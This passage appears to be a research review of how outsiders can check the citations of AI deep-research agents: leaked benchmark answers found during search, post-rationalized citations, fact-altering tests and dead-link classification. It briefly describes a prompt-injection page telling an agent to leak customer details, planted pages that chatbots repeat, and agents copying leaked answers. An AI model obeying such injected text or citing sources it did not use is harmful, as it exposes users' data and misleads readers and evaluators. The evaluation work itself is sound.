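| Tongyi Deep Research | Yes | Searches and visited pages | Retrieved pages and summaries |
| OpenAI's deep research API | Described as included | Searches and opened pages | Not mentioned |
| Gemini Deep Research | No | Visited addresses | Summarised content |

Tongyi Deep Research is an open agent from Alibaba, the Chinese company where some of the paper's researchers work. The Gemini entry describes what the researchers received when they tested Gemini in 2026. They write that commercial systems return only a summary and reference addresses. That isn't true of OpenAI's API, which also logs searches, but they did not test OpenAI's agent.

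The study examines search-time contamination, which occurs when an agent taking a test finds the test questions or answers on the web. The extra detail from Tongyi let the researchers follow each answer through the run. In one case, the agent found the answer on a homework-help website, abandoned its own reasoning and adopted that answer. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Tongyi retrieved a leaked answer at 39 steps. Its current answer was correct at 8 percent of those steps and at 90 percent of the steps that followed. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, which counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet given an answer.

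With Gemini, the researchers had to match questions against the pages it had visited and then check the matches by hand. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini had visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without it, so it would probably have got most of those 60 right anyway. The visited addresses show that Gemini had access to the leaked answers, but not whether any of them changed what it wrote. Similarly, an outsider who has only a list of visited pages can't tell whether an ordinary cited page changed what a system wrote.

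### Does OpenAI's agent cite only pages it has opened?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports that Du and colleagues had collected for DeepResearch Bench. They classified 3.5 percent of the links from OpenAI's agent as invented, compared with 13.3 percent for Google's. They suggested that OpenAI's agent might be restricted to citing pages it had visited, but they could not verify this without access to the system's internal design.

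Let *C* be the addresses a report cites, *V* the addresses the agent opened, and *R* the addresses it either opened or received in search results. The visited-pages hypothesis is that the agent opened every address the report cites (*C* ⊆ *V*). A weaker rule, *C* ⊆ *R*, would also let it cite search results it never opened. Either rule would prevent the agent from making up addresses, so a low rate of invented links doesn't favour one over the other.

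Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI's current guide describes inline citations as covering addresses found in the search results, which is closer to the weaker rule. Another 6.6 percent of the links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed but no longer opened. Rao and colleagues interpret such links as a sign that a system uses a partly outdated index to retrieve pages. An agent that tried to open a dead page on the live web would have received an error, so these links count against the hypothesis unless the agent read stored copies or the pages disappeared after it read them. The 3.5 percent would also contradict a strict rule, unless those links led to real pages that the Internet Archive had never saved.

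A case from CiteTrace shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations from outside. In spring 2026, GPT-5 cited a US government website for the Fifth National Climate Assessment, although the site had gone offline in June 2025. Seo and colleagues conclude that the model produced the address from its training data, but they note that the address carried a tag indicating it had passed through OpenAI's search infrastructure. If the search tool supplied the address, GPT-5 may have read a stored copy of the page, or it may have cited a search result without opening it. A log of that run could have narrowed down the possibilities.

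Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

1. **Logs from many runs.** An evaluator could use the API to compare each cited address with the pages the agent opened, after allowing for redirects and tracking tags. A single genuine exception would disprove the strict rule. If 3,000 independent citations produced no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions would probably be below 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.
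2. **A search service that the evaluator controls.** OpenAI's deep research models can use an outside server that provides one tool for searching and another for fetching documents. An evaluator who ran the server would know exactly what the model had fetched, and could see whether it ever cited a result it had not.
3. **Requests to break the rule.** The evaluator could put an address in the prompt and ask the agent to cite it without opening it. If the agent sometimes complied, the pattern would be a habit and not a fixed restriction. If it always refused, it might still be following its training, and only OpenAI could confirm that software enforced the rule.
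4. **Records of the original reports.** To explain the 3.5 percent, researchers would need the activity logs for the reports that Rao and colleagues tested, along with copies of the cited pages from that time.

Outsiders could collect the first three without OpenAI's help. The results would also be somewhat relevant to ChatGPT. When OpenAI opened its API to deep research models in 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* noted that ChatGPT already used the same versions of o3 and o4-mini. But ChatGPT rewrites prompts and has since moved to newer models, so the match is imperfect. The agent might behave differently with the evaluator's own search service than with OpenAI's. Even a clear result would show only that the agent had opened the page, not that it had found the claim there.

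### Why a vendor might withhold the rest

OpenAI's developer guides discuss several risks of handling research data, but don't give these risks as reasons for leaving out the text the model read. Possible reasons are security, privacy, licensing and protection from competitors. Each is a better argument against publishing everything than against giving customers a limited record of their own runs.

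Security is a concern because web pages can contain hidden instructions to an AI system. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a page with instructions for an agent to copy a customer's details into its next search query, which would send them to the attacker. The trace could therefore contain private data, even in the web addresses, and publishing it might help attackers learn which instructions work. But OpenAI recommends keeping logs to detect such attacks, and suggests that developers may want to "display these trajectories to users". Customers who receive a trace can look for signs that a page manipulated the report. A vendor could remove private data from the addresses, though an evaluator may need the full address to find the right page.

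Privacy is a stronger reason to keep traces from the public than from the person who made the request. Research agents can search a user's files and email, and Amani and colleagues found that search queries also pick up terms from earlier in a conversation, so they could not publish the donated conversations and released mock data instead. A vendor can still give users the traces of their own requests. An evaluator can use a separate account and ask only questions that reveal nothing private. Some business customers don't allow the vendor to retain their data, but the vendor could deliver the trace with the report and then delete its copy.

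Copyright and website terms make it harder to disclose what the model read. For CiteTrace, Seo and colleagues released the addresses and the text they had scored, but not the pages they had downloaded, because they could not review the terms that applied to 231,105 addresses. A vendor would have a similar problem if it supplied full copies of every page, and its contracts with publishers or data providers might add further limits. A short excerpt for each citation would reproduce much less. Parallel, a smaller company that sells search and research tools to developers, already offers excerpts, reasoning and confidence ratings for each field of a research result. This shows that a vendor can sell a product with this level of disclosure, though not that every publisher would agree to it.

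The commercial case for secrecy is strongest for the agent's reasoning and search strategy. Amani and colleagues point out that early web-browsing models learned by imitation, so detailed traces could help a competitor train a similar agent. Outsiders already reuse what they can extract. In the same study, the researchers took published, reverse-engineered instructions from some OpenAI models and gave them to other models. o4-mini searched the web for 478 of 1,000 prompts with instructions from GPT-5.3-chat, compared with 634 with its own instructions.

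This is a weaker reason to withhold the passage behind a citation. The passage comes from someone else's page and reveals little about how the agent found it or which other results it rejected. OpenAI's API already gives developers the agent's queries and the addresses of the pages it opened, which are probably more useful to a competitor than a few sentences from each cited page.

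## Does a supporting page show that the system used it?

Even if a vendor quoted the passage behind every citation, the quotation would show only that the page supports the claim. The model might still have written the claim from memory and then cited a page that supported it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They suggest that the model may choose the page superficially, for example by matching words on the page to words in its answer.

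Take the Brazilian example again, with a survey page that does support the 41 percent figure. Two research agents write the same sentence and cite that page:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the figure | The survey page | Training data |
| Sentence and link | The same | The same |
| Result of the outside check | Supported | Supported |
| What it would write if the page gave 38 percent | 38 percent | 41 percent, citing a page that gives 38 |

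The agents differ only in the last row, so researchers have to change the documents and rerun the model to tell them apart.

If a system writes the whole answer first and then looks for matching pages, its citations are always post-rationalizations and can't reflect how it arrived at the answer. A system that writes the text and citations together may cite faithfully, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

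### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again to see whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase. The added phrase isn't evidence for anything, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably matching words.

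The result depended on which document was altered. Command R+ cited the altered document in 57 percent of cases when it had earlier marked that document as relevant but not cited it, 55 percent when it had cited the document for something else, and 12 percent when the document was chosen at random.

The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations lacked faithfulness. This is the highest of three rates from a test designed to provoke unfaithful citation, so it doesn't measure how common unfaithful citations are in ordinary answers. The rates exclude tests in which the original phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. For random documents, the phrase reappeared in 936 of 1,344 tests, and the model cited the altered document in 116 of those 936. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have added the altered document while keeping the original citation.

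The test also can't show that an answer came from memory, because the model might have read the fact in the right document and then cited the wrong one.

### A control, and a test of reinforcement learning

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from the article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still available.

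Their main addition was a control that measures how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words:

Attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had selected these passages because they were cited, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100 percent when a citation anywhere in the answer counted. With the planted words, the rate was 79 to 90 percent, which is not by itself evidence of post-rationalization. For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the whole effect came from the planted words.

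In that main condition, the model followed the planted words in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one citation in seven, but pooling the three sets gives 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. On a fourth set, which used other web text, the rate was 2.9 percent. Research agents mostly read the open web, so the lower figure may be more relevant to them. However, the answers in that set were also longer, and the study can't separate the effect of answer length from that of the text source.

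Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. If learning to answer correctly also taught a model to cite honestly, the agents should have followed the planted words less often. None of them improved detectably on any question set, and R-Search was 3 percentage points worse on the web text. The study would probably have detected an improvement of about 7 points, but could have missed a smaller one.

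This makes sense because the reward didn't depend on whether a citation pointed to the passage the sentence was based on. But the researchers gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search, so the result may not hold when an agent chooses its own sources. They also acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages could legitimately cite the altered passage once it contained the words, which could explain citations that moved. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

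### Changing the facts in a passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a test much closer to the comparison between agents A and B. They found a number that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. One model followed the altered passages when asked when Apple made the first iPhone, and answered 1967. It kept the true date of 1977 when asked about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, and cited three passages, although the altered text gave 1952.

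In six open models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers the test could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with size, from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters. Commercial models may well be larger, but nobody has shown that the trend continues that far. In the four models that cited consistently, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

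The measured rates of answering from memory depend on how the researchers edited the text. At first they left the original number in passage titles, where the model could still read it, which roughly doubled the rates. Implausible replacements also raised them, because there is good reason to reject an absurd date. When the replacement dates were only two to five years from the truth, two of the Qwen models answered from memory in 4.6 and 8.5 percent of cases.

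Abbas and colleagues also ran automated support checkers on the answers, and these did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers from reading. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with the answer. That doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true number from every passage. The cited text therefore contradicted the answers from memory, and a good judge should have noticed. The checkers were small models, and a stronger LLM judge might have done better. The argument does hold for unaltered pages that agree with the model's memory, since even a perfect judge would find no contradiction there.

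The most useful finding for outsiders is that a model can answer from the page even when it could recall the fact without it. One Qwen model could give the original number for 220 of the claims without seeing any passages. When the passages contained a false number, it gave the false number in 191 of those cases and the original in the other 29.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while it answered simple questions. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which of them changed the decision to cite. The decision relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The signals at the point where the model wrote its answer were not among the most decisive. Strengthening the parts of the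 model involved in citing restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, at least in one small model answering questions about single facts.

### Tracing mistakes inside a research agent

Writing a research report takes many more steps than answering a single question from five passages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues examined three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters. A claim can lose its citation or change its meaning whenever one agent passes it to another.

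The researchers ran 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and took up to ten sentences per agent from each task. An LLM judge compared each sentence with the material that the agent had received, and sorted the mistakes into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the material does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the material supports the sentence, but only through text that had no citation.
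- **Uncited output:** the agent had cited material but gave no citation itself.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent cited some of the necessary sources and left out others.

They also traced the unsupported sentences in the final reports back through the system to find where each mistake began.

| System | Agent | Sentences or extracts with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
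| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
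| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's search summaries, which combined all the documents found for a query, were much worse. The orchestrators' large share of final-report errors is partly due to the tracing method, which starts with the agent that wrote the final text and stops at the first mistake. It therefore misses an earlier agent's mistake if the orchestrator made one too. The judge's labels matched human annotators' labels on 76 percent of 50 sentences.

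The types of mistake also differed. In AI-Q, about 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors in the final report were citation mistakes and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which used a smaller model throughout, 95 percent of final-report errors were hallucinations, and its orchestrator repeatedly cited sources for invented statistics.

Tracing still can't fully separate agent A from agent B. The judge checks whether the text an agent received supports what it wrote, but not whether that text affected the writing. An orchestrator that wrote a fact without using its notes would still pass if the notes contained that fact.

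### The access these experiments needed

All these researchers worked with models or systems that they could run themselves:

| Method | Access it needs | What a closed product usually provides |
|---|---|---|
| Planting words or changing facts | Control over every passage the model reads | Pages chosen by the vendor's search |
| Comparing word probabilities with and without the passages | The model's probability for each word, in both conditions | The finished text |
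| Copying internal signals between runs | The model's weights | No access to the weights |
| Tracing mistakes between agents | Everything each agent received and wrote | At most a log of searches and opened pages |

Abbas and colleagues tried to detect answers from memory by comparing word probabilities instead of editing the passages. Most of the answers this method flagged had come from the passages, so it would not yet be reliable even with the necessary access.

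Vendors have a reason to keep the weights private, since anyone who had them could run the model without paying. Complete logs raise the competition and copyright problems already described. Controlling the passages is easier. A developer can paste altered documents into a request to a commercial model, or have a deep research model fetch altered pages from the developer's own search server. Either method would test the commercial model but not the vendor's search.

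### Turning search off

An outsider can ask a product the same questions with web search on and off. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports. The chatbots scored 89 to 97 percent with search and 51 to 61 percent without it, so search clearly contributed to many of the correct answers. But even the scores without search were well above the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options, which suggests the models could infer quite a lot about events they had never read about.

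On more established subjects, the difference can disappear. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, found no significant improvement from search for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may still have used the pages, which could have improved some answers and made others worse, with little effect on the average. In one case, a model described the phases of clinical trials correctly without search but left them out when search was on.

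For an individual claim, the memory test is more informative when the model fails it. If the model repeatedly can't produce a specific figure without search but can with it, memory is an unlikely source. If it can produce the figure without search, the source remains unknown. The Qwen model would have passed a memory test in all 220 cases, yet it followed false passages in 191 of them. Even failure without search doesn't show that the cited page supplied the figure. When Amani and colleagues compared claims with search records, between 14 and 53 percent of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched a search result that the answer didn't cite.

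### Changing a page and asking again

An evaluator who owns a web page can put a harmless, distinctive detail on it, ask the product about that detail, then change it and ask again. If the detail appears nowhere else and the answers repeatedly follow the changes, the page must have influenced them. This test rules out memory as the source of the detail, which checking whether the page supports the answer cannot do.

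A negative result is harder to interpret. The product may have read a stored copy, found a different page, or never found the page. It may also have read the new version and rejected it. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the largest Qwen model reported the false number but objected to it in about a quarter of cases.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from live products. The researchers published one page on each of 56 topics for which reliable information was scarce, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The answers used and linked to the page in 28.6 percent of cases, used it without a link in 1.0 percent, and linked to it without using its content in 1.4 percent. Answers that linked to one of these pages therefore nearly always used its content. But the models could have learned little about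 such topics in training, so post-rationalization is least likely there. The same products could behave differently on well-known subjects.

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes* (2026), a BBC story reprinted by Namibian Sun, the reporter describes changing an article after publishing it. Some chatbots repeated the article's false information but noted that it might be a joke. After the reporter added that it was "not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. Gemini gave no source for the information. This informal trial had no control, but it shows that the method needs no special access. The evaluator can't use it to find out whether a product used the Brazilian survey page, though, because they would have to own that page.

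### When support is enough

Many readers only want to check whether a claim is right, and a supporting page lets them do that wherever the claim came from. If a doctor tells a patient the correct dose from memory, then finds the official leaflet and hands it over, the leaflet is a good reference. It may even add some assurance, because the doctor's memory and the leaflet could be two separate sources, whereas a dose copied from the leaflet has only one.

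This defence of support scores works well for settled facts that a reader can check on one page, but it is weaker when sources disagree. An agent that starts with an answer and then looks for a matching page can find support for either side of a dispute. A reader who opened the link would see that the page supports the claim, but would have no sign that the agent had passed over better evidence against it.

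A supporting page also doesn't reliably show how a system will respond when the facts change. If the survey company corrects its figure to 38 percent, a user who runs the report again will expect the new number. Agent A would supply it and agent B would not, although both had perfect scores before the correction.

The same problem arises with topics the model didn't learn about in training. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions on widely known facts and 200 on news that appeared after their training. Without search, all five answered at least 98 percent of the familiar questions correctly, but only 19 to 39 percent of the news questions. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83 percent on the news. Mistral Small reached only 42 percent, mainly because it searched for just 39 of 191 questions. It answered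 38 of those 39 correctly.

Mistral's instructions told it to search only for current information or obscure facts, so a different prompt might have changed its behaviour. Even so, a test of familiar questions would have shown almost no difference between these models. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem, without looking inside a system, by asking about recent events or obscure subjects. A high support score on such questions is better evidence of grounding than the same score on well-known facts, because a model that doesn't read the pages has much less knowledge of its own to answer from.

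## Why do cited pages fail to open, and how can invented links be told from real ones?

A cited page may fail to open because the system made up the address. More often, the page exists but the evaluator's fetcher can't read it, or its owner has removed it. An evaluator who treats every failed link as invented will misclassify real ones.

### Why a fetcher fails

When a program requests a page, the website's server normally replies with a three-digit status code. A code of 200 means success, 403 means the server refuses access, 404 means it found no such page, and 429 means the program has sent too many requests. Codes that start with 5 indicate a fault on the server. If the connection fails, the program may receive no code.

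| Cause | Example | Does it open for a reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Bot blocking | A Reddit thread that rejects rapid automated requests | Usually |
| Paywall | A subscription-only journal article | With a subscription |
| Scripts | A statistics page that shows its figures only after the browser runs a program | Yes |
| File format | A government report in PDF, when the fetcher reads only web pages | Yes |
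| Timeout | A page that takes 20 seconds to load, when the fetcher waits 15 | Yes, slowly |
| Malformed address | A printed journal reference that the evaluator's software mistakes for a link | No |
| Removed page | The US climate assessment site that went offline in June 2025 | Only in an archive |
| False success | An old address that redirects to the site's home page and returns 200 | Yes, but it is the wrong page |
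| Invented address | A news link that a model composed from the newspaper's usual pattern | No |

The status code alone often isn't enough to tell which of these happened. A removed page and an invented address both usually return 404, and a false success looks the same to a program as a working page.

A failed download doesn't show that the research agent never read the source. A website can allow one company's crawler and block others, and a search index may hold a copy of a page that has since disappeared, so the agent may have read a page that the evaluator can't open. The agent might also have read a free preprint and then cited the published article, which is behind a paywall.

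When a cited page is blocked, the agent may not have read it either, because agents run into the same barriers. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave web agents tasks that depended on a particular page, then blocked the page with obstacles such as paywalls, dead links and tests meant to keep out bots. Average success fell from 89.4 to 43.7 percent. The agents often accepted a different page with a similar title and topic. An agent that cites a blocked article may have found a legitimate copy, read only an extract in its search results, or used a different document.

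Paywalls are especially common in scientific research. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked seven research agents to find studies of how calcium binds to a heart protein, then checked every reference by hand. Five of the seven agents invented no references, but 37 percent of the real papers that the agents cited were closed or paywalled, so a fetcher without subscriptions could have failed to read them.

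### What CiteTrace's crawler could not read

Seo and colleagues tried to download every address cited in CiteTrace. Their crawler followed redirects, removed tracking tags and loaded each page in an automated browser that could run scripts. If that failed, it tried a simpler download. It then extracted the text and rejected any that was shorter than 50 characters or showed signs of a bot-blocking page.

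This fairly thorough procedure retrieved only 231,105 of 396,670 addresses, or 58.3 percent. Those addresses accounted for 63.2 percent of the claim-source pairs, because the models cited each of them about 3.5 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for the addresses that failed to open.

| Reason for failure | Addresses | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts or bot blocking | 80,517 | 48.6% |
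| PDF or Office file | 43,165 | 26.1% |
| Empty response | 29,290 | 17.7% |
| Server error or access denied | 6,662 | 4.0% |
| Timeout | 3,125 | 1.9% |
| Menu page, login page or other | 2,018 | 1.2% |
| Domain not found or expired | 788 | 0.5% |

More than a quarter of the failures were documents in formats that the crawler didn't handle. Most readers could have opened them, and a better fetcher could have read many of them. Only the last row clearly indicates a site that no longer exists or never did. The table has no separate row for missing pages on working sites, so the crawl can't show how many links the models invented.

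Failure rates also varied by type of site. The crawler failed on 67.9 percent of addresses from forums and question-and-answer sites, 55.0 percent from social media and blogs, 37.0 percent from academic sites and 19.6 percent from news sites. Seo and colleagues attribute the forum failures mainly to Cloudflare, whose software many websites use to block bots. Forums made up 16.6 percent of the addresses before the crawl and 8.6 percent afterwards. These shares are approximate because they come from a breakdown that adds up to 435,411 addresses, about 39,000 more than the stated total, but only a very large error would change the pattern.

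The share of citations that the crawler couldn't read also depended on the subject of the question. It was 47.8 percent for quantitative finance and 25.7 percent for technology. Two evaluators using the same fetcher could therefore lose very different shares of their evidence if they asked about different subjects.

### Real websites on a list of fabricated addresses

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, shows how easily an evaluator can mislabel an unreachable page. The team made the DeepResearch Bench tasks more detailed, called the new test FINDER, and ran the FACT citation check on the reports. FACT produced no usable score for three systems, including OpenAI's o4-mini deep research.

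The team attributes the missing results to websites that block scraping, addresses that don't exist, text that isn't an address, and timeouts or limits on requests. It gives examples of the first three but no counts, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

The team lists moe.gov.cn, gd.gov.cn and go.isi/mda2 as "non-existent or fabricated" addresses. The ending .gov.cn is for Chinese government bodies, and the first two appear to be the sites of China's Ministry of Education and the Guangdong provincial government. The fetcher may have failed because these sites block automated or foreign visitors, or because they respond only when the address starts with "www". The third address has no valid domain ending. A model may have invented it, or a processing step may have cut off part of a real address.

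The first two may still have been poor citations, because a ministry's home page would rarely support a specific claim. But half of the tasks are in Chinese, and an evaluator whose fetcher can't reach Chinese government sites would wrongly count some of the most authoritative sources for those tasks as fabrications.

The third cause is an error in the evaluator's own software. In one logged case, the extraction step treated a written reference as a web address, so the fetcher tried to open "Porter, M. & Heppelmann, J. (2021)", followed by an article title and the name of an engineering journal. The failed download doesn't show whether the article exists, because the fetcher had no address to open.

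### Sorting dead links with the Wayback Machine

The Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive, stores dated copies of web pages. If a dead address has a stored copy, the page probably existed. Rao and colleagues used this to separate stale links from invented ones, in five steps:

1. A program finds every web address in the text of a report by looking for the characters that start one.
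2. It asks the server for a status code without downloading the page, and makes a full request if the server rejects the short one. It identifies itself as an ordinary browser to reduce blocking.
3. If the server reports success, the link counts as working. A 403 doesn't count as a failure, because it usually indicates bot blocking.
4. Any other code starting with 4 or 5, a connection error or a timeout makes the link "non-resolving".
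5. The program looks up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine. If there is a copy from any date, the link is stale. If there is none, the link counts as "hallucinated", or invented.

The researchers applied this to about 23,300 links in DeepResearch Bench reports from ten systems. A selection shows the range:

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Stale | Classed as invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
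| Google's research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |

Across all ten systems, 5 to 18 percent of links failed to open and 3 to 13 percent were counted as invented. The invented rate was 10.7 percent for the two research agents combined, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight models with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that during a long run, an agent may blend patterns from several retrieved pages into a plausible new address.

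But the higher rate for research agents comes entirely from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. Its rate was almost three times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent, however, had a lower rate than all four of the company's search models. With only two agents, and opposite results at the two companies, the study doesn't show that research agents in general invent more links.

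A second dataset contained 168,021 links from three newer models answering questions written by experts, and 8.2 percent of the links did not resolve. The rate again varied by subject, particularly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in medicine.

### Is the invented rate a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their invented rates as conservative lower bounds, and some errors do make the rates too low. The program checks only the status code, so an invented address counts as working if the site redirects it to the home page and reports success. An invented address on a site that returns 403 isn't counted as invented either. If the Wayback Machine has saved an error page at an invented address, the link counts as stale.

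Other errors make the rates too high. If the archive never saved a real page, the link to it will look invented once the page disappears. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote, but elsewhere it gives incomplete archive coverage as one reason the rate is a lower bound, arguing that invented links could look stale. This is wrong, because a missing copy can't make an invented link look stale.

The main method also counts some working pages as non-resolving. The researchers reopened 600 doubtful addresses in an automated browser. Of the 110 that had returned a 429 error, 109 were live. Of the 65 that had produced connection errors, about half were live or at least belonged to sites that still worked. Most of the 429s came from Reddit, and the researchers had already decided to count Reddit links as working in the larger dataset. GPT-5.1 took 18.2 percent of its links from Reddit, so its non-resolving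 rate was 8.5 percent but would have been 26.7 percent if every Reddit link had counted as a failure.

The same audit is the main evidence for leaving out 403s. Rao and colleagues report that 99.7 percent of the 383 addresses with this code were "live", but the browser displayed the content of only 15.9 percent. For the other 83.8 percent, it met a paywall, a bot check or a similar barrier on a site that was clearly operating. A site that puts up its barrier before looking for the page will show the same barrier for an invented address. So for most of these addresses, the audit shows that the site exists but not that the cited page does. In the larger dataset, 403s made up between 6.6 and 17.0 percent of each model's links, so they could include a substantial number of invented links.

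A short calculation shows how much the gaps in the archive could matter. Let *s* be the stale rate and *c* the share of dead but once-real pages that the archive has saved. The links that look invented only because the archive missed the page are then:

False inventions = *s* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

For OpenAI's research agent, *s* is 6.6 percent. If the archive saved 65 percent of the dead pages, the formula gives 3.5 percent, which is the agent's entire invented rate. For Google's agent, coverage would have to be as low as 28 percent to explain the entire invented rate of 13.3 percent. Gaps in the archive are unlikely to explain the invented rates of the four OpenAI search models, because the archive had no copy of any of their roughly 110 dead links.

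### A class for links that nobody can settle

Amani and colleagues used a more cautious version of the method in September 2026. They call a link dead or invented only if the server returns 404 (not found) or 410 (permanently gone). They class timeouts, blocking and server faults as "unknown". Rao and colleagues' link-checking tool, urlhealth, is stricter still and looks up an address in the archive only after a 404.

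| Response | Main method, April 2026 | urlhealth | Four-way scheme, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Working | Working | Valid |
| 403 | Not a failure | Unknown | Unknown |
| 404 | Check the archive | Check the archive | Check the archive |
| 410 | Check the archive | Unknown | Check the archive |
| 429 | Check the archive, except for Reddit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Server fault, timeout or no connection | Check the archive | Unknown | Unknown |

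Non-resolving rates measured under different rules aren't comparable. Under the main method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of the three newer models, at 9.4 percent, and GPT-5.1 had 8.5 percent. When the researchers applied urlhealth to answers to a fifth of the questions, Claude had the lowest rate, at 4.9 percent, and GPT-5.1 the highest, at 16.0 percent. Urlhealth's stricter rule should find fewer failures in the same links, so something else must also have changed to raise GPT-5.1's rate, such as the mix of links.

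The four-way scheme keeps doubtful cases out of the invented class, but it still depends on the archive. Amani and colleagues had an unusual way to check this, although they didn't present it as a check. Their donated chat records include the search results, so they could separate cited links that the search tool had returned from links that it hadn't. A model can't have made up an address that came from its search tool. The table covers only links from search results:

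| App | Links | Unknown | Classed as invented | Dead, with an archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 159,580 | 10.4% | 3,190 (2.0%) | 2,566 (1.6%) |
| Claude | 5,409 | 9.1% | 60 (1.1%) | 77 (1.4%) |
| Grok | 1,943 | 7.7% | 5 (0.3%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 9.1% | 132 (1.7%) | 74 (1.0%) |

The method classed 3,190 of ChatGPT's links as invented even though they came from the search tool. These were most likely real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them, though the search tool may have supplied some bad addresses itself. ChatGPT also cited 8,930 links that were not in its search results, so it could have made them up. The method classed only 87 of these, or about 1.0 percent, as invented. In these records, that is half the rate for links from the search tool.

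The same numbers give a rough estimate of archive coverage. If all the dead links from search results once led to real pages, the archive had saved 45 percent of ChatGPT's, 56 percent of Claude's and 36 percent of DeepSeek's. Grok had too few dead links for a useful estimate. With coverage in that range, the formula above accounts for the entire rate of invented links for OpenAI's research agent and for both Claude models in the earlier study. For Google's agent, it leaves between 4 and 9 percent of links unexplained.

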